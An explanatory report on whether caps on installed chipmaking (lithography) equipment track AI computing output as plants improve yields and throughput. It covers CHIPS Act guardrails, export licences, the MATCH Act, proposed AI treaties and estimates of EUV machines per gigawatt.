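# Do limits on installed chipmaking equipment still track computing output as chip plants improve?

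## What is an installed-equipment cap, and why count machines?

An installed-equipment cap limits how many machines of a stated kind a country or company may have in its chip plants at one time. These are usually lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, so governments may want to limit how much computing capacity a rival or treaty partner can build. They can cap machines instead of chips because large machines in known buildings are easier to count. The number of machines can serve as a proxy for computing output only while each machine keeps producing roughly the same amount of computing, and chip plants spend a great deal of money trying to make each machine produce more.

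### One wafer's route through the plant

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Li (2023) describes the process in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide for ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography. The plant deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine shines light through a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its optics shrink the pattern onto the resist. The light changes the resist chemically, so developing washes part of it away. Etching then cuts the pattern into the film through the gaps. For some layers, the plant also bombards the wafer with ions to tune how well parts of it conduct. It then strips off the leftover resist, leaving one patterned layer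 on the wafer.

The plant repeats these steps for each layer of the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each has to line up with the others to within nanometres. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. How often the wafer returns to the lithography machines matters for a cap, because a plant has to share its lithography capacity among all those visits. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), count more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm logic chip. (Logic chips do the calculating, and "7 nm" is the trade name of a manufacturing generation; smaller numbers are newer.)

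After the last layer is finished, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. A wafer can hold anywhere from a few dozen dies to thousands, and AI processors are at the low end because they are so big. An EUV machine such as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, and the largest AI dies nearly fill it. Electrical tests identify the dies that work, and the share that work well enough to sell is called the die yield.

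A working die must be packaged before it can serve as an AI chip. The plant, or more often a separate packaging plant, mounts the die on a base that connects it to the rest of the system and places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. That memory comes from its own production lines, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes in a survey of ways to verify AI agreements.

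### The machines, and the units plants use

Two types of lithography machine matter here. An EUV machine prints with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A laser produces this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second, and the machine steers the light with mirrors because nearly every material absorbs it. An immersion DUV machine is an older type that prints with 193 nm deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water, which sharpens the image. It cannot print the finest features in a single exposure, so plants use multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several exposures or from one exposure followed by extra deposition and etching. Plants use EUV for the most critical layers, but immersion machines still print most layers on every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

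An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through a lithography machine. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production, and plants usually state their capacity in wafer starts per month. OECD's *The chip landscape* defines that capacity as the maximum number of wafers a plant can process in a month, regardless of chip type, yield or die size. A plant can therefore produce more good chips while its stated capacity stays the same.

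Availability is the share of hours in which a machine is fit to run. Utilisation is the share of those available hours in which it is exposing production wafers. Sources define both terms in several ways. Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification* explains how E10, a standard from the trade body SEMI, sorts a machine's time into six states. Even with that standard, Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* gives four definitions of availability. They differ on whether a machine counts as available while engineers run experiments on it, and on whether the total includes hours when managers have taken it out of service. INFICON's *A New Metric for the Functional Utilization that Drives Cycle Time* lists five versions of utilisation. On the definitions used here, a machine running experiments is available but not utilised.

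To limit machine-hours, a regulator would have to write one of these definitions into law and then audit the logs. Counting machines avoids the dispute over definitions, which is a good part of its appeal.

### Four things a limit can apply to

A limit on chipmaking can apply to the machines installed, the machines sold, the technical class of machine, or the output. People confuse these kinds of limit, which behave quite differently over time.

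An installed-equipment cap limits the total number of machines a country has in place, while a sales limit restricts only how many it can buy in a given period. Suppose a country has ten machines and may buy ten more each year. If it scraps none, it will have sixty after five years without exceeding the sales limit. A cap of ten installed machines would keep it at ten, whether the machines were imported, made domestically or bought second-hand from another plant. (ASML (2026) reported selling 17 used lithography machines in the first half of the year.) However, an installed cap normally lets owners replace old machines with new ones, which may be much faster. Some proposals target existing machines as well as sales, but don't cap the number installed. The Next Web reported that one bill in the US Congress would end sales of immersion DUV machines to China and ban the servicing of those already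 there.

Limits by technical class restrict which machines a buyer may have, but not how many. The American Enterprise Institute report, for instance, recommends basing export rules on measurable properties such as wavelength and overlay accuracy, which is how precisely one layer lines up with another. An installed-equipment cap also needs a class definition like this to determine which machines count towards the limit.

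Output limits apply to wafers, chips or total computing performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a treaty council limit the total number of AI chips made each year, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests on-site inspections to check that plants stay under a maximum. Output limits are much closer to what the regulator cares about, although a limit on the number of chips still allows more computing power as each chip gets faster. Checking them would also be far more intrusive, because inspectors would need continuing access to production records, including yields, which chipmakers guard closely. An installed-equipment cap is somewhat less accurate, but an inspector can check it by walking through the building.

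### Why lithography machines

A chip plant uses equipment for deposition, etching, ion implantation and inspection, and a regulator could in principle count any of it. Lithography machines attract limits partly because there are so few of them. *Financial performance*, a section of the 2025 report from ASML, the dominant maker, lists sales of 48 EUV machines and 279 DUV machines of all types. Tom's Hardware reports that 131 of the DUV machines were immersion machines. An EUV machine costs between $150 million and $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts.

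The machines are also hard to hide and last a long time. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) describes chipmaking equipment as large enough to fill rooms and easy to damage, so the maker's own staff typically help install it. As of 2021, Khan knew of no precedent for diverting it from one plant to another in China. ASML says that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. An inspector can therefore expect to find this year's machines again next year, and can ask about any that are missing.

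ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and accounts for about 90% of immersion DUV shipments, with Japan supplying most of the rest. A regulator can therefore check a plant's declared count against the delivery records of one or two companies. This may not remain true for immersion DUV machines. TrendForce, citing Reuters reporting from July 2026, describes a state-backed Shanghai group that is leading China's production of its own immersion machines. A cap would formally cover these too, but inspectors would have no independent delivery record for them.

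Khan gives another reason to single out lithography, which is that each type of lithography machine serves a fairly narrow range of chip generations, while some other equipment serves many. A plant that cannot get the right lithography machines has no reason to buy the rest of the production line, so controlling lithography has the same effect as controlling several types of equipment. But he notes that a country facing limits only on lithography can concentrate its subsidies there, and he treats wider controls as insurance.

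Khan was writing about export bans. A cap has a second weakness because of multi-patterning. If only lithography machines are in short supply, the plant can buy more deposition and etching equipment, which the cap doesn't cover, and use it to do part of the lithography machines' work, getting more fine layers out of each exposure.

### Three tests of the count

The count is a good proxy for computing output if three conditions hold. Output has to rise with the count. Output per machine has to stay stable, or at least change in a way the regulator can predict. The machine also has to be a binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits total output at the time.

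A hypothetical plant shows how computing output can change while the number of machines stays the same. The plant has ten lithography machines, the most its cap allows, and makes chips of a single, unchanging design, with 60 dies per wafer.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines installed | 10 | 10 |
| Exposure passes per machine per year | 1.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Passes each wafer needs on these machines | 50 | 48 |
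| Finished wafers per year | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Die yield | 50% | 80% |
| Good dies per year | 6 million | 12 million |

Over three years, the plant's engineers speed up the machines, cut their idle time, and drop two passes from the process, which together raise wafer output by a quarter. They also eliminate many of the defects that were ruining dies, so each wafer yields 1.6 times as many good dies. The plant now makes twice as many good dies in total, but the inspector still counts ten machines on every visit and correctly reports that the plant has complied.

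The machine count passes the test of rising output. An eleventh machine in year 4 would add another 1.2 million good dies, so the cap still limits output. The count fails on stability, because each machine now accounts for twice as many good dies as it did in year 1. Doubling in three years is about 26% growth a year, and a regulator who had expected that rate could have written a falling limit into the cap from the start. A limit of five machines in year 4 would have kept output at 6 million good dies. But the rate is hard to know in advance, because it depends on the plant's own engineers and on records that the regulator may never see.

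Suppose that in year 4 the plant's owner can buy only enough high-bandwidth memory for 8 million AI chips. Memory now limits output. The regulator could remove three of the ten machines without changing the number of finished AI chips, because the other seven can still supply 8.4 million good dies. If the memory shortage eased while all ten machines were still in place, output would rise by half, to 12 million.

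Evidence from real plants is mixed on this last test. ASML's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet its customers' demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), so chipmakers as a group would install more machines if they could get them. That is decent evidence that machines are scarce worldwide, but weaker evidence about any one country. Some of those customers are also memory makers, whose machines relieve a different shortage. For China, the American Enterprise Institute report lists logic chips, memory and packaging as three separate bottlenecks and ranks logic as the most consequential. The OECD cautions that assessments based only on wafer capacity become increasingly incomplete as advanced packaging grows in importance. A regulator who relies on a count of lithography machines therefore also has to monitor the supply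 of memory and packaging.

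## Which capacity limits have been set or proposed for chip plants?

Governments have limited the floor space of chip plants, the equipment shipped to them, and the classes of machine that particular buyers may have, but none appears to cap the number of lithography machines installed in another country's plants. Some AI researchers have drafted treaties that would limit the chips themselves. Writing these measures meant deciding what to do about a plant that makes more chips without getting bigger, so they are a useful guide to how a machine cap might work.

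### The CHIPS Act guardrails

The nearest thing in US law to a numerical limit on a chip plant is a condition on subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build plants in the United States. In return, a company agrees not to undertake a "material expansion" of its chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years after the award. If it does, the government can recover the full grant plus interest, according to the law firm Crowell. These conditions, known as guardrails, bind only companies that take the money, so they don't apply to a Chinese chipmaker such as SMIC.

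The rule's effect depends on what counts as a material expansion. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, gives the current definition in its guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions*. An existing plant expands materially if its capacity rises more than 5% above the figure in the company's agreement "due to the addition of a cleanroom, production line or other physical space". A cleanroom is the dust-free hall where the machines stand. Building a new plant always counts as a material expansion.

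Under this definition, an existing plant expands materially only if its capacity rises by more than the set amount and the increase comes from added space. A plant that raises its capacity by 30% by putting faster machines in its existing cleanroom far exceeds that amount, but it hasn't expanded materially because it has added no space.

The Department of Commerce's March 2023 draft rule on CHIPS Act funding referred to both equipment and physical space in defining the expansion of a chip plant. Chip companies objected that plants have to upgrade their equipment regularly to stay competitive, and that each upgrade can raise capacity a little. Officials accepted this point and defined expansion by physical space in the final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). They reasoned that cleanroom space indicates a plant's capacity, is much easier to monitor than wafer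 starts, and does not ordinarily change when a plant upgrades its equipment.

The last of those is an odd advantage to list, because floor space stays steady through an upgrade only because it doesn't capture whatever growth the upgrade brings. A count of machines stays steady for much the same reason.

The Department of Commerce left some doubt about how far the exclusion goes. When companies asked for a higher threshold, it replied that 5% was sufficient for ordinary upgrades to plants and production lines. But upgrades in existing space would not need a 5% allowance if they didn't count at all. The definition is binding and requires added space, so the better reading is that these upgrades are excluded, though a cautious company might ask the department before a very large one.

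The words "production line" are also hard to apply. Suppose a company fills an empty corner of an existing cleanroom with new machines. If a production line counts only when it comes with new space, the company can do this freely. If any new line counts, officials have to decide when a batch of new machines amounts to a line. Similarly, if a plant adds a small cleanroom and upgrades its old machines in the same year, someone has to work out how much of the extra capacity is "due to" the new room.

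The rule measures a chip plant's capacity in wafer starts per year. The draft used wafer starts per month, but companies asked for a yearly figure so that one unusual month would not distort it. Plants that bond finished wafers together report stacked wafers instead, and packaging plants report packages. Ruining fewer dies doesn't change a plant's wafer starts, so yield gains don't raise its measured capacity, even if the plant has added space.

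Take the hypothetical ten-machine plant described earlier, and suppose that it stands in China and that its owner has accepted a CHIPS grant. Its agreement records a capacity of 200,000 wafers a year, so new floor space may add at most 10,000. Over three years its engineers raise output by 50,000 wafers and double the number of good dies, all inside the existing building. The plant has used none of its allowance. On the wording of the definition, different kinds of improvement would fare as follows:

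| Change at an existing plant | Effect on wafer starts per year | Counts towards the 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| New cleanroom | Increase | Yes |
| Faster machines in the existing cleanroom | Increase | No |
| Fewer exposure passes per wafer | Increase | No |
| Fewer defects, so higher die yield | None | No |
| Chip design with more performance per wafer | None | No |

Plants that make older chips may expand further. The rule treats logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older as "legacy" chips. Once new space has added 10% to an existing legacy plant's capacity, the plant has undergone "significant renovations" and no longer qualifies as an existing plant. Its owner can still expand it if the plant makes legacy chips and at least 85% of its output by value ends up in products used in the host country. For many legacy plants in China, growth beyond 10% therefore depends on where the products containing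 their chips are used.

Companies complained that a 5% threshold would in practice freeze a plant's capacity for ten years, and some wanted the legacy threshold raised to 15% or 25%. Officials refused to change either threshold. Spread over ten years, 5% is about 0.5% a year, which looks severe next to the 26% annual growth in good dies at the hypothetical plant. But the companies had already won the argument over what the percentage applies to, which probably helped them more than a few extra percentage points would have.

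The rule's September 2023 definition described expansion only at "an existing facility", which suggested that a company could build an entirely new plant without breaking its agreement. According to the Federal Register notice correcting the definition, this effect was unintended. The amended definition explicitly covers new plants.

Setting the baseline capacity was also difficult. Companies pointed out that plants often run below the capacity they were designed for, and that some were still waiting for machines. The rule leaves the baseline to each company's agreement with the government, which the two can later amend by mutual consent. A baseline for a limit on machines would be easier to set, because the regulator could count the machines in the building on an agreed day, though the regulator would still need a rule for machines on order.

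### Licences for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix face an additional limit because their plants in China depend on American equipment. Samsung makes flash storage chips in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. The Diplomat (2025) notes that both companies already faced strict restrictions on expanding these plants for a decade. US export controls separately require them to get permission to bring in the equipment at all.

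In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the Validated End-User programme, which let selected foreign chipmakers bring most American goods, software and technology into their Chinese plants without a licence for each shipment. The Trump administration ended this permission in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, gave the companies 120 days to apply for ordinary licences. BIS said it intended to grant licences to operate existing plants, but not "to expand capacity or upgrade technology". Fortune (2025) reported that Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, also lost its permission.

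Licensing every shipment separately would have required up to 1,000 approvals a year for the two companies' plants, according to a US government estimate that TrendForce cites from South Korean press reports. The US government moved to yearly approvals instead, and Tom's Hardware reports that it granted both companies licences for 2026. These allow them to operate and maintain their plants, but not to expand freely.

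A yearly licence limits the equipment and parts supplied each year. The companies have to forecast which types they will need and how many, and industry observers told the Korean press that accurate forecasts may be difficult. The US government has apparently not published a maximum number of machines or an equivalent of the CHIPS Act's 5% limit. "Capacity" could mean wafer starts or chips, and officials can decide case by case.

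The licences restrict upgrades much more than the guardrails do. Samsung could replace an old machine with a faster one in the same cleanroom without breaking any guardrail, but it might not get the licence. If a machine breaks after its manufacturer has stopped making that model, the plant may need to replace it with a newer model, which may well be faster. A licensing officer could reasonably call that either maintenance or expansion.

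Yield gains don't count against the licences unless they require controlled equipment. TrendForce describes Korean chipmakers as moving from expansion to survival in China, with yields now a priority. This is weak evidence that equipment limits are driving the focus on yields, since every chipmaker wants better yields anyway, but it is what one would expect from a company that cannot add machines and still wants to sell more chips. As yields improve, the same machines produce more usable chips, so a machine count becomes an outdated measure of output.

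One advantage of the licences over a fixed cap is that they expire every year, so officials can respond to rising output by approving less equipment the next time, without rewriting a law. However, this leaves companies less certain whether a plant worth billions of dollars will be able to run.

### Lithography controls by class and buyer

Export controls on lithography machines vary in strictness by machine and customer. The Netherlands controls what ASML may export, and Japan controls the exports of Nikon and Canon, the other two makers. The United States controls American machines and components. Since October 2022, it has done so through rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and can change without a vote in Congress.

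The simplest restriction is on EUV machines. ASML has never shipped one to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Since ASML is the only seller, China's allowance of imported EUV machines is in effect zero. This is the only case where output per machine doesn't matter to the regulator, because better yields and longer running hours add nothing when there are no machines. The limit would stop working only if China built its own EUV machines.

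The Netherlands began limiting exports of some immersion DUV machines in 2023, but other models remained on sale, and China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. The rules don't limit how many machines of a permitted model a Chinese company can buy for a permitted plant.

Other controls depend on who is buying. American rules single out "advanced-node" plants, which make logic chips more advanced than the 16/14 nm generation, DRAM below 18 nm, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Tom's Hardware gives the example of cryogenic etching machines, which cut patterns into very cold wafers. Existing rules restrict shipments of these machines to an advanced-node plant, but not to a plant in the same city that makes older chips.

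These controls account for upgrades in a sense, because a better machine may fall into a forbidden class and a better process may turn a permitted plant into an advanced one. They do not account for yield, the hours a machine runs, or the number of permitted machines installed alongside it. Because the controls do not cap that number, a country such as China could double its fleet of permitted machines while every seller complied with the rules.

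### What the MATCH Act would add

A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would close much of this gap. It is the bill mentioned earlier that would end sales of immersion machines to China. Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The House bill had 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. Senators introduced their own version that month.

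The bill was narrowed within weeks, but Freifeld reported for Reuters that the revised text still restricted immersion DUV machines countrywide. A countrywide rule stops every Chinese plant from buying the machines, so nobody has to check which plant a machine really went to. A buyer-based rule would require that check, because it lets a plant making chips for washing machines buy a machine that a plant making AI chips cannot.

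For other kinds of equipment, the bill's restrictions apply only to certain buyers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes restrictions on deposition, etching, testing and measuring equipment for any advanced-node plant in China and for named companies, including SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. These restrictions would partly block multi-patterning, which a cap on lithography machines alone would still allow.

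The bill would also stop companies from servicing equipment already in the covered plants. Without spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, a machine will probably be out of action for more hours. The servicing ban would therefore reduce the output of each installed machine, whereas the other measures would at most slow its growth.

Most of the machines come from companies outside the United States, so the bill depends on allies. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching restrictions on sales and servicing. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. A House committee text from April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also requires the most important equipment and plants to be identified within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and again every year for five years. The list could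 therefore change with the technology, but it would cover only types of equipment and places, without limiting quantity.

Supporters also want to make the controls harder to undo. BIS wrote the existing rules and could withdraw them, but ChinaTalk points out that no future administration could reverse the MATCH Act's controls on its own, because they would be law. For the same reason, a badly chosen threshold could also be harder to change.

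In early December 2026 the MATCH Act was not yet law but was close to a vote. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) suggested that it would slip into the next year. Later that day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg, reported that the text included the MATCH Act. On 9 December an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), said that a vote could come that week.

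The Dutch government objects mainly to the US applying its law to Dutch exports. Its foreign ministry told POLITICO that such extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the rules already in place, and his trade minister flew to Washington to lobby against it. The same objection would apply to a machine cap that one country imposed on another's exporters.

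ASML objects on commercial and strategic grounds. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated €5 billion to €7 billion, but thought ASML could make up most of that by selling to other customers. This seems plausible because ASML does not expect to have enough capacity to meet demand in 2027 and 2028.

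ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has also argued that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and China was already developing its own immersion machines before the bill existed. But his argument is relevant to the choice between a sales ban and a cap on installed equipment, since only the cap would cover machines China makes for itself.

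If the countrywide restriction became law and allies followed it, the number of foreign immersion machines in China could no longer rise legally. This would come close to an installed-equipment cap, implicitly set at the number of machines China had imported when the ban took effect. An ordinary cap would let owners replace worn-out machines with newer models, but the ban would stop them from importing replacements, so the fleet would slowly shrink. A company could still raise yields at its existing plants and devote a larger share of its wafers to AI chips without breaching the ban.

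### Proposals motivated by AI

The controls described so far mostly target China's technological and military strength. Researchers who fear that AI itself could become catastrophically dangerous have proposed treaty limits that would apply to every signatory, including the United States.

Scher and colleagues drafted the most detailed of these proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under Article VI, monitors would track AI chips from the plants that make them, and a plant whose chips they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The article would also control transfers of chipmaking equipment to prevent anyone from secretly setting up a plant outside the system. It does not set a limit on how many lithography machines a country may have.

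Under this kind of treaty, by contrast, if a plant gets twice as many good dies from each wafer, monitors will see twice as many chips leave the building. If the treaty council had set a yearly limit on AI chips, the plant would reach it after starting fewer wafers. Neither better yields nor a faster lithography machine would let it make more AI chips than the limit allows. It could still increase its computing output by making better chips, unless the council limited total computing performance.

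The drawback of any output limit is that it requires closer inspection. Monitors would need to know how many good dies each wafer produced, or at least follow the dies through testing and packaging. The Commerce Department faced an easier version of this problem when it wrote the guardrails rule, and it defined expansion by floor space partly because floor space was easier to monitor.

The treaty's control over equipment transfers could make a machine cap easier to add later. A register showing where each lithography machine went would give inspectors most of the information they need to count a country's machines. The draft uses this information to find secret plants, but if the council lost confidence in the chip records, it could also use the information to check them, or to set a cruder limit until it resolved the problem.

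A complete moratorium on new AI hardware would set permitted production at zero, so nobody would need to estimate how many wafers the machines can make or how much computing capacity those wafers would provide. But it would need a clear definition of an AI chip, because the same plants and machines also make processors for phones and ordinary servers. Those plants would stay open, and their engineers would keep reducing defects and speeding up machines while making other products. Much of what they learned would carry over to AI chips. If the moratorium ended after five years, the same machines could probably produce considerably more AI computing capacity than when it began.

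## How does a number of lithography machines convert into computing capacity?

A plant's yearly output of computing capacity depends on how many wafers its lithography machines can finish and how much computing each wafer provides. The calculation is simple, but chipmakers don't disclose most of the numbers it requires.

### From machines to wafers to computing

Multiplying the 8,760 hours in a year by a machine's availability and utilisation gives the hours it spends exposing production wafers. Multiplying those hours by its throughput, in wafers per hour, gives its exposure passes for the year, and dividing by the passes each wafer needs gives the number of finished wafers:

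Wafers per year = machines × throughput × 8,760 × availability × utilisation ÷ exposure passes per wafer

Throughput here means a machine's speed while it is exposing wafers. Effective throughput is the average over all available hours, including idle ones, so it equals throughput times utilisation. A calculation that starts from effective throughput should leave out utilisation, because including it would count the idle time twice.

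In year 1, each of the hypothetical plant's ten machines made 1.0 million passes, which together were enough to finish 200,000 wafers. A machine would make that many passes in a year at 150 wafers per hour with 90% availability and 85% utilisation.

The rest of the conversion concerns what is on the wafers:

Computing capacity per year = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × performance per die × share of wafers given to AI chips

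The plant's wafers yielded 6 million good dies in year 1. If all of them were for AI chips and each could do 500 trillion operations per second, the plant added 3 × 10²¹ operations per second that year to the computing capacity of whatever chips the owner already had.

### Small gains add up

Every term in the two formulas multiplies output except passes per wafer, which divides it. A 10% rise in throughput, yield or performance per die therefore raises computing output per machine by 10%. (For a percentage such as availability, a 10% rise means going from 80% to 88%, not to 90%.) Cutting the number of passes by 10% raises output by about 11%, because 1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11.

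When several factors improve at once, their growth rates roughly add. If throughput rises by 5%, yield by 4% and performance per die by 20% in one year, the sum is 29% and the actual increase in output per machine is 31%. At that rate, output per machine would double in a little over two and a half years. Adding is less accurate when the changes are bigger. Over three years, the hypothetical plant gained 20% in passes per machine, 4% from needing fewer passes per wafer and 60% in yield, which sum to 84%, but its output rose by 100%.

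The factors also affect one another. A chipmaker can speed up a lithography machine by using less light on each exposure, but this may blur the pattern and ruin more dies. A bigger die does more work, but fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. So a regulator would do better to track performance per wafer, which combines dies per wafer, yield and performance per die, than any of the three alone.

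The formulas give the most computing that the lithography machines can support, and a plant will make less if it runs short of something else. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry analysis linking AI tools to 3–5% higher equipment throughput in some plant operations, but cautions that in a factory with several independent constraints, a 5% gain at one point may do nothing for the machine that limits output. Some advances don't enter the formulas at all. The same paper describes how NVIDIA, TSMC and the software company Synopsys sped up certain calculations for reticle patterns by 40 to 60 times. These calculations are done before any wafer reaches a lithography machine, so the speedup by itself doesn't increase the number of wafers the machine can expose in an hour.

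### Machines per gigawatt

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, worked through an example in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He estimated how many EUV machines it takes to make enough Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, to fill a data centre with one gigawatt of power capacity.

Patel put the requirement at about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, which goes into HBM. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, but only about 20 of them need an EUV machine. The other layers use older machines, so they would count in this conversion only if the cap covered immersion machines. The 3 nm wafers therefore need about 1.1 million EUV passes, and Patel said the other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

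He didn't break down the remainder, but other evidence makes it possible to check. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, cites reports that SK Hynix uses four EUV layers in one generation of DRAM and five in the next. Assuming that a 5 nm wafer needs no more EUV passes than a 3 nm one, the sum is as follows:

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total EUV passes |
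|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | up to 20 | up to 0.12 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4 to 5 | 0.68 to 0.85 million |
| All | 231,000 | | about 1.8 to 2.1 million |

So 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt is a sound figure. Patel then assumed that an EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers per hour and runs for 90% of the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 591,000 passes a year. Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which he rounded to three and a half.

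Memory accounts for around 40% of these passes. A country that made its own logic chips but bought all its memory abroad would need only about two EUV machines per gigawatt. A cap based on 3.5 machines per gigawatt would allow it roughly two-thirds more computing than the regulator intended.

Patel also put the cost of three and a half machines at about $1.2 billion, and the cost of building the gigawatt of data centre capacity they supply at roughly $50 billion. If machines were the binding constraint, raising their output by 10% would supply another 100 megawatts, or about $5 billion worth of data centre. If the number of machines were capped, their owners would therefore have a very strong incentive to speed them up.

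### How fast the machines really run

The weakest number in the estimate is the throughput of 75 wafers per hour. ASML rates its NXE:3800E at 220 wafers per hour and the older NXE:3600D at about 160. Patel didn't explain why his figure is so much lower, but it presumably already accounts for idle time and for exposures that need more light than the rating assumes. Applying 80% utilisation as well would raise the answer to 4.2 machines per gigawatt, but would probably count idle time twice.

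Chen inferred an even lower speed from an equipment order. In March 2026 SK Hynix disclosed that it was buying about $8 billion of EUV equipment, which Chen took to be around 40 machines. He assumed that half of them would serve an expansion of 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, with five EUV layers per wafer. Each machine would then handle 25,000 wafer passes a month, or about 43 an hour if it runs 80% of the time.

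This is fairly weak evidence, because SK Hynix may have ordered machines for other lines or later growth. Chen's result depends directly on how many machines he assigns to this expansion. But Chen and Patel agree that real machines run well below their rated speed.

The choice of speed makes a big difference to the conversion:

| Assumed speed of an EUV machine | Passes per year | Machines per gigawatt |
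|---|---|---|
| ASML's rating for the NXE:3800E, 90% availability | 1.73 million | 1.2 |
| Patel's 75 wafers per hour, 90% availability | 591,000 | 3.4 |
| Chen's inference from the SK Hynix order | 300,000 | 6.7 |

The highest answer is nearly six times the lowest. A regulator who based a cap on ASML's published rating would greatly overestimate how much computing each machine delivers today, and so would allow far too few machines for the intended output. Using today's real speed would get the current output right, but owners could then raise output a lot by running their machines closer to the rating.

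How much computing capacity a machine yields also depends on who owns it. In 2021 TSMC said that it had 50% of the world's installed EUV machines but produced 65% of all wafers exposed with EUV, up from 60% a year earlier, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant*. If so, an average TSMC machine exposed nearly 1.9 times as many wafers as an average machine elsewhere. Part of the difference is probably because TSMC started mass production with EUV earlier than some rivals. Even so, a treaty that allowed two countries the same number of machines could leave one with much more computing capacity than the other.

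### Testing 700 machines and 200 gigawatts

Patel projected that the world would have about 700 EUV machines by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would be enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

His machine count looks about right, or slightly low. He started from 250 to 300 machines and added 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and more each year after that, reaching 100 in 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC had 130 EUV machines in mid-2024, or 56% of the world's total, which implies about 230 worldwide. ASML sold another 48 in 2025, so there were at least 280 by the end of that year.

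In July 2026 ASML said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, to about 110. The world will have about 760 machines at the end of 2030 if capacity reaches 110 a year and stays there, or about 685 if it stops at 85. By October the company was exploring ways to go beyond the planned increase for 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), so the higher figure now seems more likely.

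The 200-gigawatt figure is less certain because Patel said he was ignoring improvements in throughput per machine for simplicity. If effective throughput were 50% higher, at 112.5 wafers per hour, each machine would make 887,000 passes a year. A gigawatt would then need about 2.25 machines, and 700 machines could supply about 310 gigawatts a year.

A 50% increase by 2030 would require growth of about 11% a year, which is not excessive. TSMC doubled the number of wafers each of its EUV machines processed per day between 2019 and 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*.

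Patel's other big simplification works in the opposite direction. His 200 gigawatts assumes that every EUV machine makes only AI chips, though he acknowledged that phones and PCs need some of the wafers. With throughput up by half, AI would need just under two-thirds of the fleet to reach 200 gigawatts, so the two errors could offset each other and leave his total about right. A smaller problem is that machines delivered during 2030 would not work for the whole year. If 100 of the 700 arrived evenly over the year and started work immediately, the fleet would do the work of about 650.

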